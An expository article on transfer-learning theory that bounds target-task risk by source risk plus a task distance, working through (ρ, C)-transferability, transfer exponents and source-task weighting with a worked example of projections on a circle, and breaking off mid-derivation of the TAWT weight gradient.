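# Transferable representations: bounding risk on a new task by source risk plus a task distance

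## Tasks, representations and excess risk

In transfer learning, a machine learning model reuses on a new task what it learned on earlier ones. It usually reuses a representation, which is a function that turns a raw input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers from which a simple rule can make predictions. This reduces the number of labelled examples the new task needs. Chen, Crammer and colleagues (2021), in *Weighted Training for Cross-Task Learning*, trained the language model BERT to tag words with their part of speech. It reached 34% accuracy when trained on only 100 labelled sentences, and 49% when trained first on three related language tasks, with about 9,000 sentences each, and then on 100 sentences of the tagging task.

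Learning theorists try to back such gains with a guarantee, usually an upper bound on the error on the new task, made up of the error on the old tasks plus a distance between the old and new tasks. Such a bound can be correct but too loose to be useful, so it helps to define exactly what it bounds.

### Definitions

A task is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. Tasks can differ in their distribution of inputs, in how those inputs are labeled, or in both. The source tasks, numbered 1 to T, supply the data that train the representation. The target task, numbered 0, is the new task on which we want to reuse the representation, typically with few labels.

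A loss function scores one prediction against one label; squared error is a common choice. The risk of a predictor on a task is its expected loss on a fresh input-label pair from that task. We can't compute the risk exactly because the task's distribution is unknown, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over n labelled examples.

A predictor in this theory consists of a representation φ, from a class Φ, that turns the input into features, and a head f, from a class F, that turns the features into a prediction f(φ(x)). In the BERT experiments, the head is the last linear layer and the representation is everything beneath it. Φ is normally much richer than F. L_t(φ, f) denotes the risk of the pair on task t.

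Excess risk is risk minus the lowest attainable risk, so it depends on what counts as attainable. *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), compares a predictor with the best function of any kind. Chen and colleagues compare it with the best pair that Φ and F allow. The gap between these benchmarks is the approximation error, which comes from working with a limited class and which no amount of data removes. The narrower benchmark is the natural one for questions about transfer, so excess risk here means risk minus the lowest risk attainable with the allowed representations and heads.

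It remains to score a representation on its own, without a head. Comparing parameters does not work. As *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) notes, when both parts are linear one can multiply the features by any invertible matrix and let the head undo it, and every prediction stays the same. The useful quantity is the best-head risk,

L*_t(φ) = the minimum of L_t(φ, f) over all heads f in F,

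that is, the risk on task t with φ fixed and the best possible head on top. It leaves out the luck of the sample altogether, since finding the best head for certain would take unlimited data.

### An example on a circle

We can compute all of this by hand in a two-dimensional example. Let the inputs lie uniformly on a circle of radius √2 around the origin, so that x = (√2 cos ψ, √2 sin ψ) with ψ uniform. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 (cos² averages to 1/2), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Therefore, for any fixed vector v, the average of (v·x)² is the squared length of v.

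Write u(θ) for the unit vector (cos θ, sin θ). The representation at angle θ is the projection φ_θ(x) = u(θ)·x, which keeps one number out of two. A head multiplies that number by some a. The task at angle α has label y = u(α)·x, with no noise, and the loss is squared error. All tasks share the same inputs and differ only in their labels. The risk is then

|a·u(θ) − u(α)|² = a² − 2a cos(θ − α) + 1.

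This is smallest at a = cos(θ − α), which leaves

L*_α(φ_θ) = 1 − cos²(θ − α) = sin²(θ − α).

So the best-head risk depends only on the angle between representation and task. It is 0 when they line up, 1/4 at 30°, 1/2 at 45° and 1 at 90°. Nonlinear heads do no better, because once the projection is known, the perpendicular coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative. Rotating a representation by 180° doesn't change the risk, since the head can flip the sign. Setting θ = α gives risk 0, so the lowest attainable risk is 0 for every task, and excess risk equals risk.

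The number to remember is the risk of always predicting zero. Setting a = 0 gives exactly 1, whatever the task.

(One technicality: many theorems, Chen and colleagues' among them, want a loss between 0 and 1. If heads satisfy |a| ≤ 1, which excludes none of the best ones, the squared error here never exceeds 8, and dividing by 8 meets the requirement.)

### Training in two stages, and fine-tuning

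The procedure that most of the theory analyses has two stages. Stage one uses source data only. Somebody picks weights ω_1, …, ω_T, non-negative and summing to 1, and then searches for a single representation φ and a separate head f_t for each source that together minimise the weighted sum of empirical risks,

ω_1 L̂_1(φ, f_1) + … + ω_T L̂_T(φ, f_T).

Common source weights are 1/T each or proportional to sample size, and neither choice depends on the target. Stage two discards the source heads, freezes the representation and fits one new head to the target labels, again by minimising empirical risk. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, study the same procedure with squared error and linear heads, a setting similar to that of the circle.

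Suppose the source task is at 0° and the target is at 30°. With unlimited source data, stage one learns θ = 0° and a source head of a = 1, giving source risk 0. Stage two shrinks the head to cos 30° ≈ 0.87, giving target risk 1/4. Keeping the old head would give 2 − 2 cos 30° ≈ 0.27, so refitting helps a little. It helps a lot for a target at 90°, where it reduces the risk from 2, twice that of predicting zero, to 1. But for the target at 30°, no number of target labels will bring the risk below 1/4, because the direction is frozen.

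Fine-tuning lifts that restriction by continuing to train the source-trained representation, along with the head, on the target data. On the circle, it can turn the projection from 0° to 30° and reduce the risk to 0. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) describes the same effect in many dimensions, where gradient descent can rotate the encoder and change its learned subspace. The paper adds that when the new head starts with small weights, most of the change may happen in the head, and the frozen analysis remains a fair approximation.

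Freedom to change the representation does not always help, though. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, built a target that depends on 21 features and started the network with 20 of them already correct. The network had to learn the missing feature from 4,000 examples in 500 dimensions. With the features frozen, test loss never fell below a certain level. Fine-tuning every layer at the same rate drove the training loss to nearly zero but damaged the 20 good features, and the network generalised poorly. Training the head much faster than the layer beneath it preserved the old features and did much better on test data.

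Chen and colleagues prove their theorem for a frozen representation, but in their BERT experiments they fine-tune the whole model. The theorem therefore does not cover the 49% accuracy.

### Why error shrinks with the square root of the data

Even with the right representation, a head fitted to finitely many labels is not the best head. The extra risk is the estimation error, and the standard argument for its size, which Bartlett and colleagues lay out, takes three differences. Let g minimise the empirical risk R̂ over some class, and let g* minimise the true risk R. Then

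R(g) − R(g*) = [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(g*)] + [R̂(g*) − R(g*)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because g minimises R̂. The last bracket concerns one fixed predictor, and an average of n independent losses differs from its expectation by roughly 1/√n. The first bracket is harder to bound because training selected g for its low loss on this sample, which biases its empirical risk downwards. The cautious approach is to bound the largest deviation over the entire class.

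For a class of N predictors and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on how far an average strays from its mean) gives the following: with probability 1 − δ, every deviation is at most

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

The logarithm of the number of candidates measures the complexity of a finite class. For an infinite class of classifiers, the measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In both cases the error is of order √(complexity/n), so halving it takes four times as much data. Bartlett and colleagues report that this rate can't be improved in the worst case, because for every learning method some distribution forces an error of that order. The error can fall faster on easier problems, such as when some predictor in the class is perfect and the error falls roughly as complexity/n.

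Freezing the representation helps because the number of target labels needed in stage two depends only on the complexity of the heads. In Du and colleagues' linear setting, where all tasks share one representation, learning the target from scratch gives an error of order d/n, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of target labels. With a learned representation of dimension k, the error is of order k/n plus a term that shrinks as source data accumulate. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the part that depends on target labels falls a hundredfold.

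For large networks, the same formula can be too loose to be useful. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent any of 2 to the power 32 million predictors, so ln N is about 22 million. With 100,000 examples, the deviation bound is about 10.5, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

### Three grades of informativeness

A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the risk of a trivial predictor. On the circle, any bound of 1 or more on the target risk is vacuous. A useful bound must at least be non-vacuous, and even that is hard to achieve for neural networks. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound for the small language model GPT-2 that becomes non-vacuous as the calibration set grows. Random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits. The bound is 20.11 bits with a calibration set of size 32,000 and 14.84 bits with one of 200,000, which is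 still about twice the measured loss of 7.37 bits.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives tighter bounds by compressing the fine-tuning update to a model into very few bits, so that the complexity term depends on the number of bits rather than on billions of parameters. The guaranteed accuracies are within 6–11% of what the fine-tuned models achieve. But the main guarantees apply to new problems from the training distribution, so they do not by themselves bound risk on a different task.

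A higher grade is to beat target-only learning, the baseline that ignores the sources and trains on target data alone. A bound of 0.6 on the circle is non-vacuous, yet it is no reason to use the source if the target labels alone already guarantee 0.3. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning*, make this their test, and they judge earlier bounds for adapting between domains often too loose to tell helpful transfer from harmful. For linear regression they have an exact condition. In its simplest case there is one auxiliary task, with the same weight and noise variance σ² as the main task and labels on the same N inputs of dimension d. The auxiliary labels help exactly when the mean squared difference between the two tasks' true predictions is below

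2σ²d / (N − d − 1).

With d = 10, the threshold is σ² at N = 31 and only 0.02σ² at N = 1,011. The same auxiliary task can help when labels are few and do harm when they are plentiful. (The circle is a poor place to study this. Its labels carry no noise, so two target examples in different directions determine α completely, and target-only learning then has risk 0. What the circle does isolate is the error that survives unlimited source data when the representation stays frozen.)

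The remaining criterion is that a bound should be computable before anyone has labelled much target data, because with enough labels the target risk can be measured directly. Zhu and colleagues show that when a model is chosen independently of a labelled sample from a new distribution, the complexity penalty disappears and only a Hoeffding term is left. For a loss between 0 and 1, a thousand such labels are enough to estimate the risk to within about 0.04 at 95% confidence, without using a task distance.

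When the risk on a new task cannot be estimated numerically in advance, a correct ranking of the candidate sources would still be useful. Transferability estimation methods try to rank source models by how well each would perform after fine-tuning, using much less computation than fine-tuning them all. The methods that *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) examines still take a labelled target set as input. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025), a survey, describes such scores as a filter to apply before training. A warning of poor transfer would be most valuable when source and target differ greatly, but according to *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025), metrics that use the source data are unreliable in that case, as with the broad image collection ImageNet-21K and a data set of cars.

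On the circle, the right ranking is by angle to the target. The inputs are the same for every task, so only the labels provide information about that angle.

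## What it means for a representation to be transferable

With unlimited data from a source at 0°, training on the circle finds the representation at 0° exactly. With finite data it ends up a few degrees off. This barely raises the source risk, which is sin²θ and so only 0.01 for an error of 5.7°. But the same error can raise the risk on a target at 30° by 0.09.

Transferability limits this kind of damage. Roughly, it requires that a representation that is nearly optimal on the source tasks do nearly as well on the target task as the representation that unlimited source data would produce.

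### The definition

Chen and colleagues make the idea precise as follows. A source-optimal representation, written φ̄, minimises the weighted sum of best-head risks over the source tasks,

ω_1 L*_1(φ) + … + ω_T L*_T(φ).

Let e(φ) be the amount by which a representation φ exceeds that minimum. This is its excess source risk. Then φ is (ρ, C)-transferable, for positive constants ρ and C, if every source-optimal φ̄ satisfies

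L*_0(φ) − L*_0(φ̄) ≤ C · e(φ)^(1/ρ).

The left side is the extra target risk of φ compared with φ̄, not with the best representation for the target. If φ̄ has a target risk of 0.90 and φ has a target risk of 0.91, the loss is only 0.01. The right side is also relative. With two equally weighted sources on the circle, at 0° and 90°, every representation has an average source risk of (sin²θ + cos²θ)/2 = 1/2, so e is 0 everywhere, although no single projection works well for both sources.

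The constant C determines how much excess source risk can add to the target risk. When ρ = 1, an excess of 0.01 adds at most 0.01·C. For other exponents, C depends on the units of the loss. Dividing the squared error by 8, as many theorems require, does not change C when ρ = 1 but divides it by √8 when ρ = 2, so constants from different papers are hard to compare.

The exponent ρ matters more when errors are small. With C = 1, the limits on extra target risk are:

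| Excess source risk | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A larger ρ requires more source data. If excess source risk falls as the inverse square root of the number of source examples, then halving the bound on excess target risk takes 4 times as many examples for ρ = 1, 16 times as many for ρ = 2 and 256 times as many for ρ = 4. When losses lie between 0 and 1, a larger ρ also gives a weaker condition, so the smallest ρ that satisfies the condition is the most informative.

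### The exponent on the circle

Put one source at 0° and the target at an angle α between 0° and 90°. The source-optimal representation is the projection at 0°, the excess source risk is e = sin²θ, and the extra target risk is

sin²(θ − α) − sin²α = sin θ · sin(θ − 2α),

by the identity sin²A − sin²B = sin(A + B) · sin(A − B).

If α = 0, the right side is sin²θ, which is e itself. The condition holds with ρ = 1 and C = 1.

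If α lies strictly between 0° and 90°, the factor sin(θ − 2α) is at most 1 in size, so the extra target risk is at most |sin θ| = √e and the condition holds with ρ = 2 and C = 1. No smaller exponent ρ works. If the representation is turned away from the target by a small angle t (in radians), then θ = −t and the extra target risk is sin t · sin(t + 2α), or about t · sin 2α, while e is about t². Dividing the extra risk by e^(1/ρ) gives roughly sin 2α · t^(1 − 2/ρ). For any ρ below 2, this grows without limit as t shrinks, so no constant C satisfies the condition.

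This happens because the source risk is flat at the source optimum, so a small displacement raises it only in proportion to the square of the displacement. The target risk has its minimum elsewhere and still slopes at that point, so it changes in proportion to the displacement itself. This argument does not depend on the circle, so in smooth problems we should expect ρ = 2 whenever the best representations for source and target differ, and ρ = 1 when they coincide and both risks curve upwards around the shared optimum.

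Chen and colleagues note that earlier work, including that of Du and colleagues, proved the favorable exponent ρ = 1 in certain simple models. But in Du and colleagues' linear setting, all tasks share one representation. Chen and colleagues wrote their definition to cover tasks whose best representations differ, and for such tasks ρ = 1 is the exception.

Because ρ describes the limit of very small errors, it can make transfer look worse than it is at larger errors. For a target at 1°, the smallest exponent is 2, yet an excess source risk of 0.01 adds at most 0.0135 to the target risk, not much more than the 0.01 for a target at 0°. The square-root behaviour only takes over once the excess source risk falls to about 0.001.

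The condition also concerns the worst direction of error. For the target at 30°, a miss of 5.7° away from the target raises its risk by 0.091, but an equal miss towards the target lowers it by 0.081. If both are equally likely, the average extra risk is e · cos 2α, or 0.005, which is proportional to e, as if ρ were 1. Past 45° the average is negative, so imprecise source training lowers the target's risk on average.

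### A useless source can pass

At α = 90° the extra target risk is sin θ · sin(θ − 180°) = −sin²θ, which is never positive. The condition therefore holds for every representation, with any ρ and any C, so transfer is excellent by this measure. Yet the source-optimal representation has a target risk of 1, the same as always predicting zero. Better source training increases the target risk. The representation at θ = 90° has the highest possible source risk and a target risk of 0, and reducing the excess source risk from 1 to 0.01 raises the target risk to 0.99.

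The problem also occurs at angles other than 90°. Very close to the source optimum, the smallest constant C that works with ρ = 2 approaches sin 2α, which is 0.34 for targets at both 10° and 80°. The pair (ρ, C) is therefore the same for both targets, but source training with unlimited data leaves a target risk of 0.03 at 10° and 0.97 at 80°.

So (ρ, C)-transferability alone guarantees nothing about performance on the target. It limits the harm from having finite source data, where φ̄ is the representation that more data would lead to. Whether φ̄ is good for the target depends on the task distance, which is sin²α in this example. A bound on target risk therefore has to include both the effect of finite source data and the task distance.

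### Which representations must satisfy the condition

As stated, the definition applies to one representation at a time, so it imposes almost no constraint. If φ has any excess source risk, a large enough C satisfies the inequality, because the loss never exceeds 1. The condition is restrictive only when the same ρ and C must hold for many representations.

Chen and colleagues' theorem for two-stage training needs this only near the source optimum. With high probability, the representation that stage one produces has an excess source risk below a certain radius, which shrinks as source data accumulate. Representations outside the radius may transfer as badly as they like, since training will almost certainly not produce them. On the circle this can improve the constant a good deal. For a target at 1° and ρ = 2, covering all representations takes C = 1, but C = 0.14 is enough for those with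 excess source risk up to 0.01. (When the algorithm also learns the source weights, the theorem needs the condition for every weighting in an allowed range, because nobody knows in advance which one the algorithm will choose.)

This relief may have no practical effect for large networks. The radius is an estimation error, and for a million-parameter network the simple bound on that error was far above 1, the largest possible excess risk. With such a large radius, every representation counts as near the optimum, including ones that no sensible training run would reach.

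The words "every source-optimal φ̄" cause a different difficulty with the two equally weighted sources at 0° and 90°, where every representation is source-optimal and e is always 0. The definition then allows no extra target risk relative to any other representation, so only the projection at the target's own angle passes. The theorem requires only that each φ near the optimum pass against one source-optimal representation. Every φ passes here because it can be compared with itself. This weaker requirement does not make the sources more useful, because the task distance uses the worst source-optimal representation, which is at right angles to the target and has a target risk of 1.

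### The choice of heads

Both best-head risk and transferability depend on which heads are allowed. Allowing nonlinear heads makes no difference on the circle, but restricting the heads matters a lot. Suppose the only head is a = 1, with no refitting for the target. The risk of the representation at θ on a task at α becomes 2 − 2cos(θ − α). For a target at 90°, the condition no longer holds trivially. Its smallest exponent is 2, and an excess source risk of 0.01 can raise the target risk from 2 to 2.20.

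At the opposite extreme, suppose the heads include every function and no representation in the class loses any information. A head can then undo any representation, so all representations have the same best-head risk on every task. Transferability holds trivially and the task distance is 0. But the representation hasn't helped, because we must still learn an arbitrary function from the target labels. A claim that a representation transfers well therefore means little unless we also specify how simple the heads are.

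### The transfer exponent for whole predictors

Chen and colleagues adapted their condition from one on whole predictors, with no separate representation. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, call ρ a transfer exponent if some constant C satisfies

C · E_P(h) ≥ E_Q(h)^ρ

for every predictor h in the class, where E_P(h) and E_Q(h) are its excess risks on the source and the target. Rearranged, this bounds excess target risk by a constant times excess source risk to the power 1/ρ, which looks like the condition for representations. But here the left side is the whole excess target risk. A predictor that is perfect on the source must be perfect on the target too, so a source that is useless at 90° cannot pass.

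The drawback is that an exponent often doesn't exist. On the circle, there is none unless α = 0. Hanneke and Kpotufe mostly assume that the best source classifier is also best on the target, and note that dropping this assumption adds that classifier's excess target risk to the bound. In a later paper, *Adaptive Sample Aggregation in Transfer Learning* (2024), they account for this in the definition itself by adding a term for the worst excess target risk among predictors that minimise source risk. This term serves the same purpose for predictors as the task distance does for representations.

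The transfer exponent can also be below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. In their example, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the correct label changes at 0, and the learner has to find this threshold. Target inputs are spread evenly, while source inputs are concentrated near 0, with a density proportional to |x|^(γ−1) for some γ between 0 and 1. A threshold placed at a small distance t from 0 misclassifies a fraction t/2 of the target inputs and t^γ/2 of the source inputs. If γ = 1/2, a source error of 0.01 means that t is 0.0004 and the target error is 0.0002. Source examples are then more useful than target examples, because more of them fall near the threshold. Up to constants, n source examples give a target error of 1/n², compared with 1/n for n target examples.

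Thinning out the source inputs near the threshold has the opposite effect. Hanneke and Kpotufe thin them out on one side of the threshold, using the same density formula with γ ≥ 1, and the smallest exponent from source to target becomes γ. In the reverse direction it is 1. Transfer can thus be easier one way than the other, which no symmetric measure of distance can express. Source and target inputs also don't have to overlap. For linear classifiers through the origin, the exponent is 1 when the source inputs lie on one sphere and the target inputs lie on a larger or smaller sphere with the same centre.

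Chen and colleagues' definition only requires ρ to be positive, so it also permits ρ below 1. But this case, called super-transfer, requires the target risk to rise more slowly than the source risk around the source optimum. When the two tasks have different best representations and the risks are smooth, the slope argument shows that the target risk rises faster.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a matching lower bound for ρ ≥ 1, so a tighter proof could not remove the need for more source data when the exponent is large. When target labels are too scarce to help and labels can be very noisy, for every learner there is some source and target pair with exponent ρ on which its excess target risk is, with constant probability, at least of order (d/n)^(1/(2ρ)), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of source examples. The 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold increases in data at the start of this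 section correspond to this rate.

### A function in place of an exponent

McNamara and Balcan (2017), in *Risk Bounds for Transferring Representations With and Without Fine-Tuning*, study a representation learned on a source task and then frozen. Their condition requires a non-decreasing function ω such that a representation with source risk r has best-head risk at most ω(r) on the target. This ω is unrelated to the source weights, and ω(r) need not be a power of r. The condition does not compare the representation with a source-optimal one.

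On the circle, the smallest such function is sin²(α + arcsin √r) until the angle in brackets reaches 90°, and 1 after that. For a target at 30°, ω(0) = 0.25 and ω(0.01) = 0.34. The function now includes the risk from having the wrong source, which is its value at 0. For a target at 90°, ω(r) = 1 for every r, which shows the failure that (ρ, C)-transferability hides.

The absolute form loses the distinction between two problems with different remedies. An ω of 0.34 might come from a poor source, which more source data won't fix, or from a good source and too few examples. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, list McNamara and Balcan's bound as one of a handful that use no divergence between the source and target distributions. Only the assumed ω describes how the tasks are related, so a bound of this kind can be no more informative than the ω someone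 can justify.

The following table applies the definitions to the circle, with the source at 0°.

| Condition | Target at 30° | Target at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ρ = 2, C = 1 | any ρ, any C |
| Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020 | no exponent exists | no exponent exists |
| Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024 | exponent 2, added term 0.27 | exponent 2, added term 2 |
| McNamara and Balcan | ω(0) = 0.25 | ω = 1 throughout |

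The added terms in the third row exceed the task distances, 0.25 and 1, because a whole predictor keeps its source head.

### When the two tasks use different losses

All of these conditions measure source and target with the same kind of loss. Much pre-training does not fit that description. A model may learn to fill in the missing parts of images, with squared error as its loss, and later serve to classify images. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining*, therefore give the pre-training task its own loss, its own labels and its own heads, which they call decoders. Two representations h and h′ satisfy (C, β)-transferability if

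(best-head target risk of h) − (best-head target risk of h′) ≤ C · (best-decoder pre-training risk of h − that of h′)^β.

The exponent β corresponds to 1/ρ. In their theorem, h is the pre-trained representation and h′ is the best one for the pre-training task, so the theorem again compares h with the source optimum.

The definition is ambiguous about which inputs the target risk refers to. The displayed inequality uses the symbol for risk on the target's own inputs, but the line below it explains a different symbol, for risk on the pre-training inputs with the target's labels. The two risks can differ considerably, because the pre-training inputs may be images with patches masked out while the target's inputs are whole images.

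The proofs show that the condition concerns risk on the pre-training inputs. The proof of the main theorem applies the condition to that risk, and the proof for image reconstruction bounds the same quantity. The theorem also contains a separate term for the distance between the two input distributions. That term would be unnecessary under the displayed version, since the inequality would already concern the target inputs. The definition should therefore be read as a statement about a change of labels and loss, while the distance term accounts for the change of inputs.

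Deng and colleagues prove the condition for two kinds of pre-training, which most others in this area do not attempt. They cover the context encoder, a network that learns to reconstruct corrupted images, and a transformer-based masked autoencoder, which learns to restore missing patches. Both have β = 1/2, or ρ = 2, for a later two-class problem with a linear head.

The square root arises for a different reason here than on the circle. For the context encoder, Deng and colleagues assume that some encoder and decoder reconstruct the images perfectly, so the excess pre-training risk is an average squared difference between two sets of outputs. The classification loss changes at most in proportion to the absolute difference between predictions, and an average absolute difference is at most the square root of the average squared difference. Going from squared error to a loss of this kind therefore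 introduces a square root even when a single representation is best for both tasks.

The constant deserves as much attention as the exponent. The main text treats it as a fixed number, but the appendix gives it, up to a numerical factor, as

√d · ‖θ*‖ / √s,

where d is the number of outputs of the decoder, θ* is the best classification head, and s measures how strongly the best decoder uses the feature direction that it uses least. If the decoder ignores some direction altogether, s is 0 and the constant is infinite. That makes sense, because pre-training could then ruin the direction at no cost to itself, and the classifier might depend on it. It is bound to happen when there are more features than decoder outputs. The same weakness appears with several source tasks, where the remedy is task diversity.

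### Who could check it

Verifying (ρ, C)-transferability requires knowing the best-head target risk of every representation near the source optimum. Source data can't provide these risks, and anyone with enough target labels to estimate them all accurately could pick the representation with the lowest risk without using the condition. Hanneke and Kpotufe face the same obstacle with whole predictors. They describe the weak modulus, the tightest link between source and target risk, as unknown beforehand and hard to estimate because it depends on the lowest attainable risks, which are also unknown.

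An easier check would be to train on growing amounts of source data, measure the target risk each time, and see how fast it levels off. This could reveal poor transfer but could not rule it out, because training runs sample typical errors and the condition concerns the worst error within the radius. On the circle, if errors fall equally on both sides of the source optimum, the average extra target risk is proportional to e, which suggests ρ = 1, although the condition needs ρ = 2. The level that the target risk approaches is also unknown and would have to be extrapolated.

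The remaining option is to derive the condition from assumptions about the data, as Deng and colleagues do. The assumption of perfect reconstruction and the size of s are then unverified, but both concern pre-training and require no target labels. The classification head θ* still depends on the target task, so this approach cannot give the full value of the bound in advance.

A learner can sometimes do without knowing the exponent ρ. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that, when source and target share a best classifier, choosing the predictor with low target error from among those with low source error achieves the best possible rate without knowing ρ. Not knowing ρ does little harm to learning in that setting, but it prevents anyone from stating beforehand how large the target error will be.

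## The task distance, and weighting source tasks to shrink it

The task distance measures the target risk that remains no matter how much source data the learner has. It depends on how much weight each source task gets, so a learner who can choose the weights may be able to shrink it.

### The definition

For source weights ω, Chen and colleagues define the task distance as

dist(ω) = sup L*_0(φ̄) − L*_0(φ*_0),

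where φ*_0 is the best representation for the target and the supremum, or largest value, runs over every source-optimal φ̄. Its unit is target risk, which lets it stand as a separate term in a bound on excess target risk.

With one source at 0° on the circle, this is the familiar sin²α, or 0.25 for a target at 30°.

The distance compares representations and ignores differences that a new head can correct. A source at 0° and a target at 180° give every input opposite labels, yet the distance between them is 0 because the head can flip the sign. The name "distance" is slightly misleading, since the triangle inequality fails. Tasks 30° apart are at distance 0.25, but two such steps in the same direction give a distance of 0.75, more than 0.25 + 0.25. Small distances between successive tasks in a chain therefore guarantee little about transfer from the first task to the last.

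### Constant labels

The distance between two tasks on the circle is the same in both directions, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the source task labels every input 0. A head of a = 0 then predicts perfectly on top of any projection, so every representation is source-optimal, including the one at right angles to the target. The distance to a target at 30° is therefore 1, the largest possible value here. In the reverse direction, training on the task at 30° finds the projection at 30°, and a head of 0 on top of it predicts the constant label perfectly, so the distance is 0.

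The definition can identify a useless source because it takes the supremum over tied representations. If it took the best of them instead of the worst, it would rate constant labels as perfect preparation for every task. But the worst case is also pessimistic, because real training does not systematically pick the worst one. With constant labels and a head of 0, the source loss on the circle does not depend on θ, so gradient descent leaves the representation where it started, and a good initial representation stays good. *Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing source weights is a well-defined problem only once there is a rule for breaking such ties, and suggests using the optimum closest to the starting point.

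Constant labels also appear in experiments. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) studies source weighting when the training problem has many solutions. It uses a mixture of 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples and 9,000 in which a single full stop replaces the answer. The method runs two slightly different copies of a training step, selects one using validation data, and differentiates through it to determine how to adjust the source weights. It therefore looks for a good solution among those that fit the sources, whereas the task distance assumes a bad one.

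### Larger representations

The distance also depends on the representation class Φ. Suppose a representation can now keep two numbers instead of one, by multiplying the input by any 2×2 matrix, and a head can combine the two linearly. If the sources are at 0° and 60° and both have positive weight, only an invertible matrix fits both perfectly. A head can recover any direction from the output of an invertible matrix, so the distance is 0 for every target.

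But the representation and the target head now both take more data to learn, because the representation has four entries instead of one angle and the head has two coefficients instead of one.

A larger class is also not enough by itself. If the only source is at 0°, a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and discards the second is still optimal for the source, so the distance to a target at 30° stays at 0.25. The larger class contains representations that suit the target, but training is guaranteed to find one only if fitting the source labels requires it.

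### What the weights change

In the earlier example, projections keep one number, the sources are at 0° and 60°, and the target is at 30°. For any weights, we can find the source-optimal angle by adding one arrow per source. Each arrow's length is the source's weight, and its direction is twice the source's angle, because projections at 0° and 180° are equivalent. The source-optimal angle is half the direction of the sum, and if the sum has length r, the lowest weighted source risk is (1 − r)/2.

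| Weight at 0° | Weight at 60° | Source-optimal angle | Weighted source risk | Task distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0° | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.9° | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 12.6° | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30° | 0.25 | 0 |

The two risks move in opposite directions. Tuning the weights for low source risk would put all the weight on one source, and each source alone is at distance 0.25 from the target, the largest distance in the table. With equal weights, no projection fits both sources, but the best compromise is exactly the projection the target needs.

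Equal weights also reduce the extra target risk caused by small source errors. The excess source risk at angle θ is r·sin²(θ − 30°) and the extra target risk is sin²(θ − 30°), so the representation is transferable with ρ = 1 and C = 1/r = 2. With the single source at 0°, the exponent ρ was 2.

How far weighting can reduce the distance depends on the sources. These two can produce any angle from 0° to 60°, so for a target at 90° the best choice is to put all the weight on the source at 60°, which leaves a distance of 0.25. Adding a third source at 120° would make every angle possible, but it would also make equal weights the worst choice. The three arrows would cancel, so every projection would have a weighted source risk of 1/2 and the distance would be 1 for every target. Weights of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32 bring the distance to the target at 30° back to 0, but now r = 0.02 and C = 50, so an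 excess source risk of only 0.01 can add 0.5 to the target risk. A weighting with zero distance can therefore still be a poor choice if source data are limited.

Chen and colleagues claim that weights can bring the distance to 0 if, for every representation, some source has a best-head risk no higher than the target's and some source has one no lower. But their proof picks new weights for each representation, whereas training uses the same weights for all of them. The condition can therefore hold even when the sources are useless. Suppose one source labels every input 0 and the other labels each input −1 or 1 by a fair coin toss. Their best-head risks are 0 and 1 for every projection, and the target's risk always lies in between, so the condition holds. But for any choice of weights, all projections have the same weighted source risk, and the distance is 1.

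Weights can matter even when the distance is already 0. In *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning* (2022), all tasks share a representation and the learner chooses how many examples to draw from each of M sources. If the target is identical to one source and the other sources are uninformative, sampling all M sources equally takes M times as many source examples as sampling by relevance to the target.

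### Target-Aware Weighted Training

Chen and colleagues turn the distance into a training objective. The lowest attainable target risk does not depend on the weights, so minimising the distance amounts to minimising the best-head target risk of the source-optimal representation. Their algorithm, Target-Aware Weighted Training or TAWT, does this with empirical risks:

minimise L̂_0(φ, f_0) over ω, φ and f_0,

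where φ must be a representation that stage one would produce with the weights ω.

This is a nested optimisation. The inner problem is to train a representation for given weights, and the outer problem is to choose the weights whose representation does best on the target. Target labels influence the representation only through the weights. With three sources there are just two free weights, so fitting them to a hundred labelled sentences carries much less risk of overfitting than training the whole network on those sentences. However, the method provides no information about a target until some target labels exist.

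(The equivalence with the task distance is not exact when there are ties. The nested problem may pick the tied representation that suits the target best, while the distance takes the worst. For the source with constant labels, the nested problem reaches a target risk of 0, although the distance is 1.)

Trying out many weightings would mean retraining each time, so TAWT needs the derivative of the target risk with respect to each weight. The implicit function theorem supplies it. At the inner optimum, the weighted source gradients cancel:

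ω_1 ∇L̂_1 + … + ω_T ∇L̂_T = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the representation's parameters. Raising ω_t slightly upsets this balance, and the representation has to move until the gradients cancel again. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted source risk, the required movement per unit of weight is −H⁻¹∇L̂_t. The target risk therefore changes at the rate

g_t = −∇L̂_0 · H⁻¹ ∇L̂_t.

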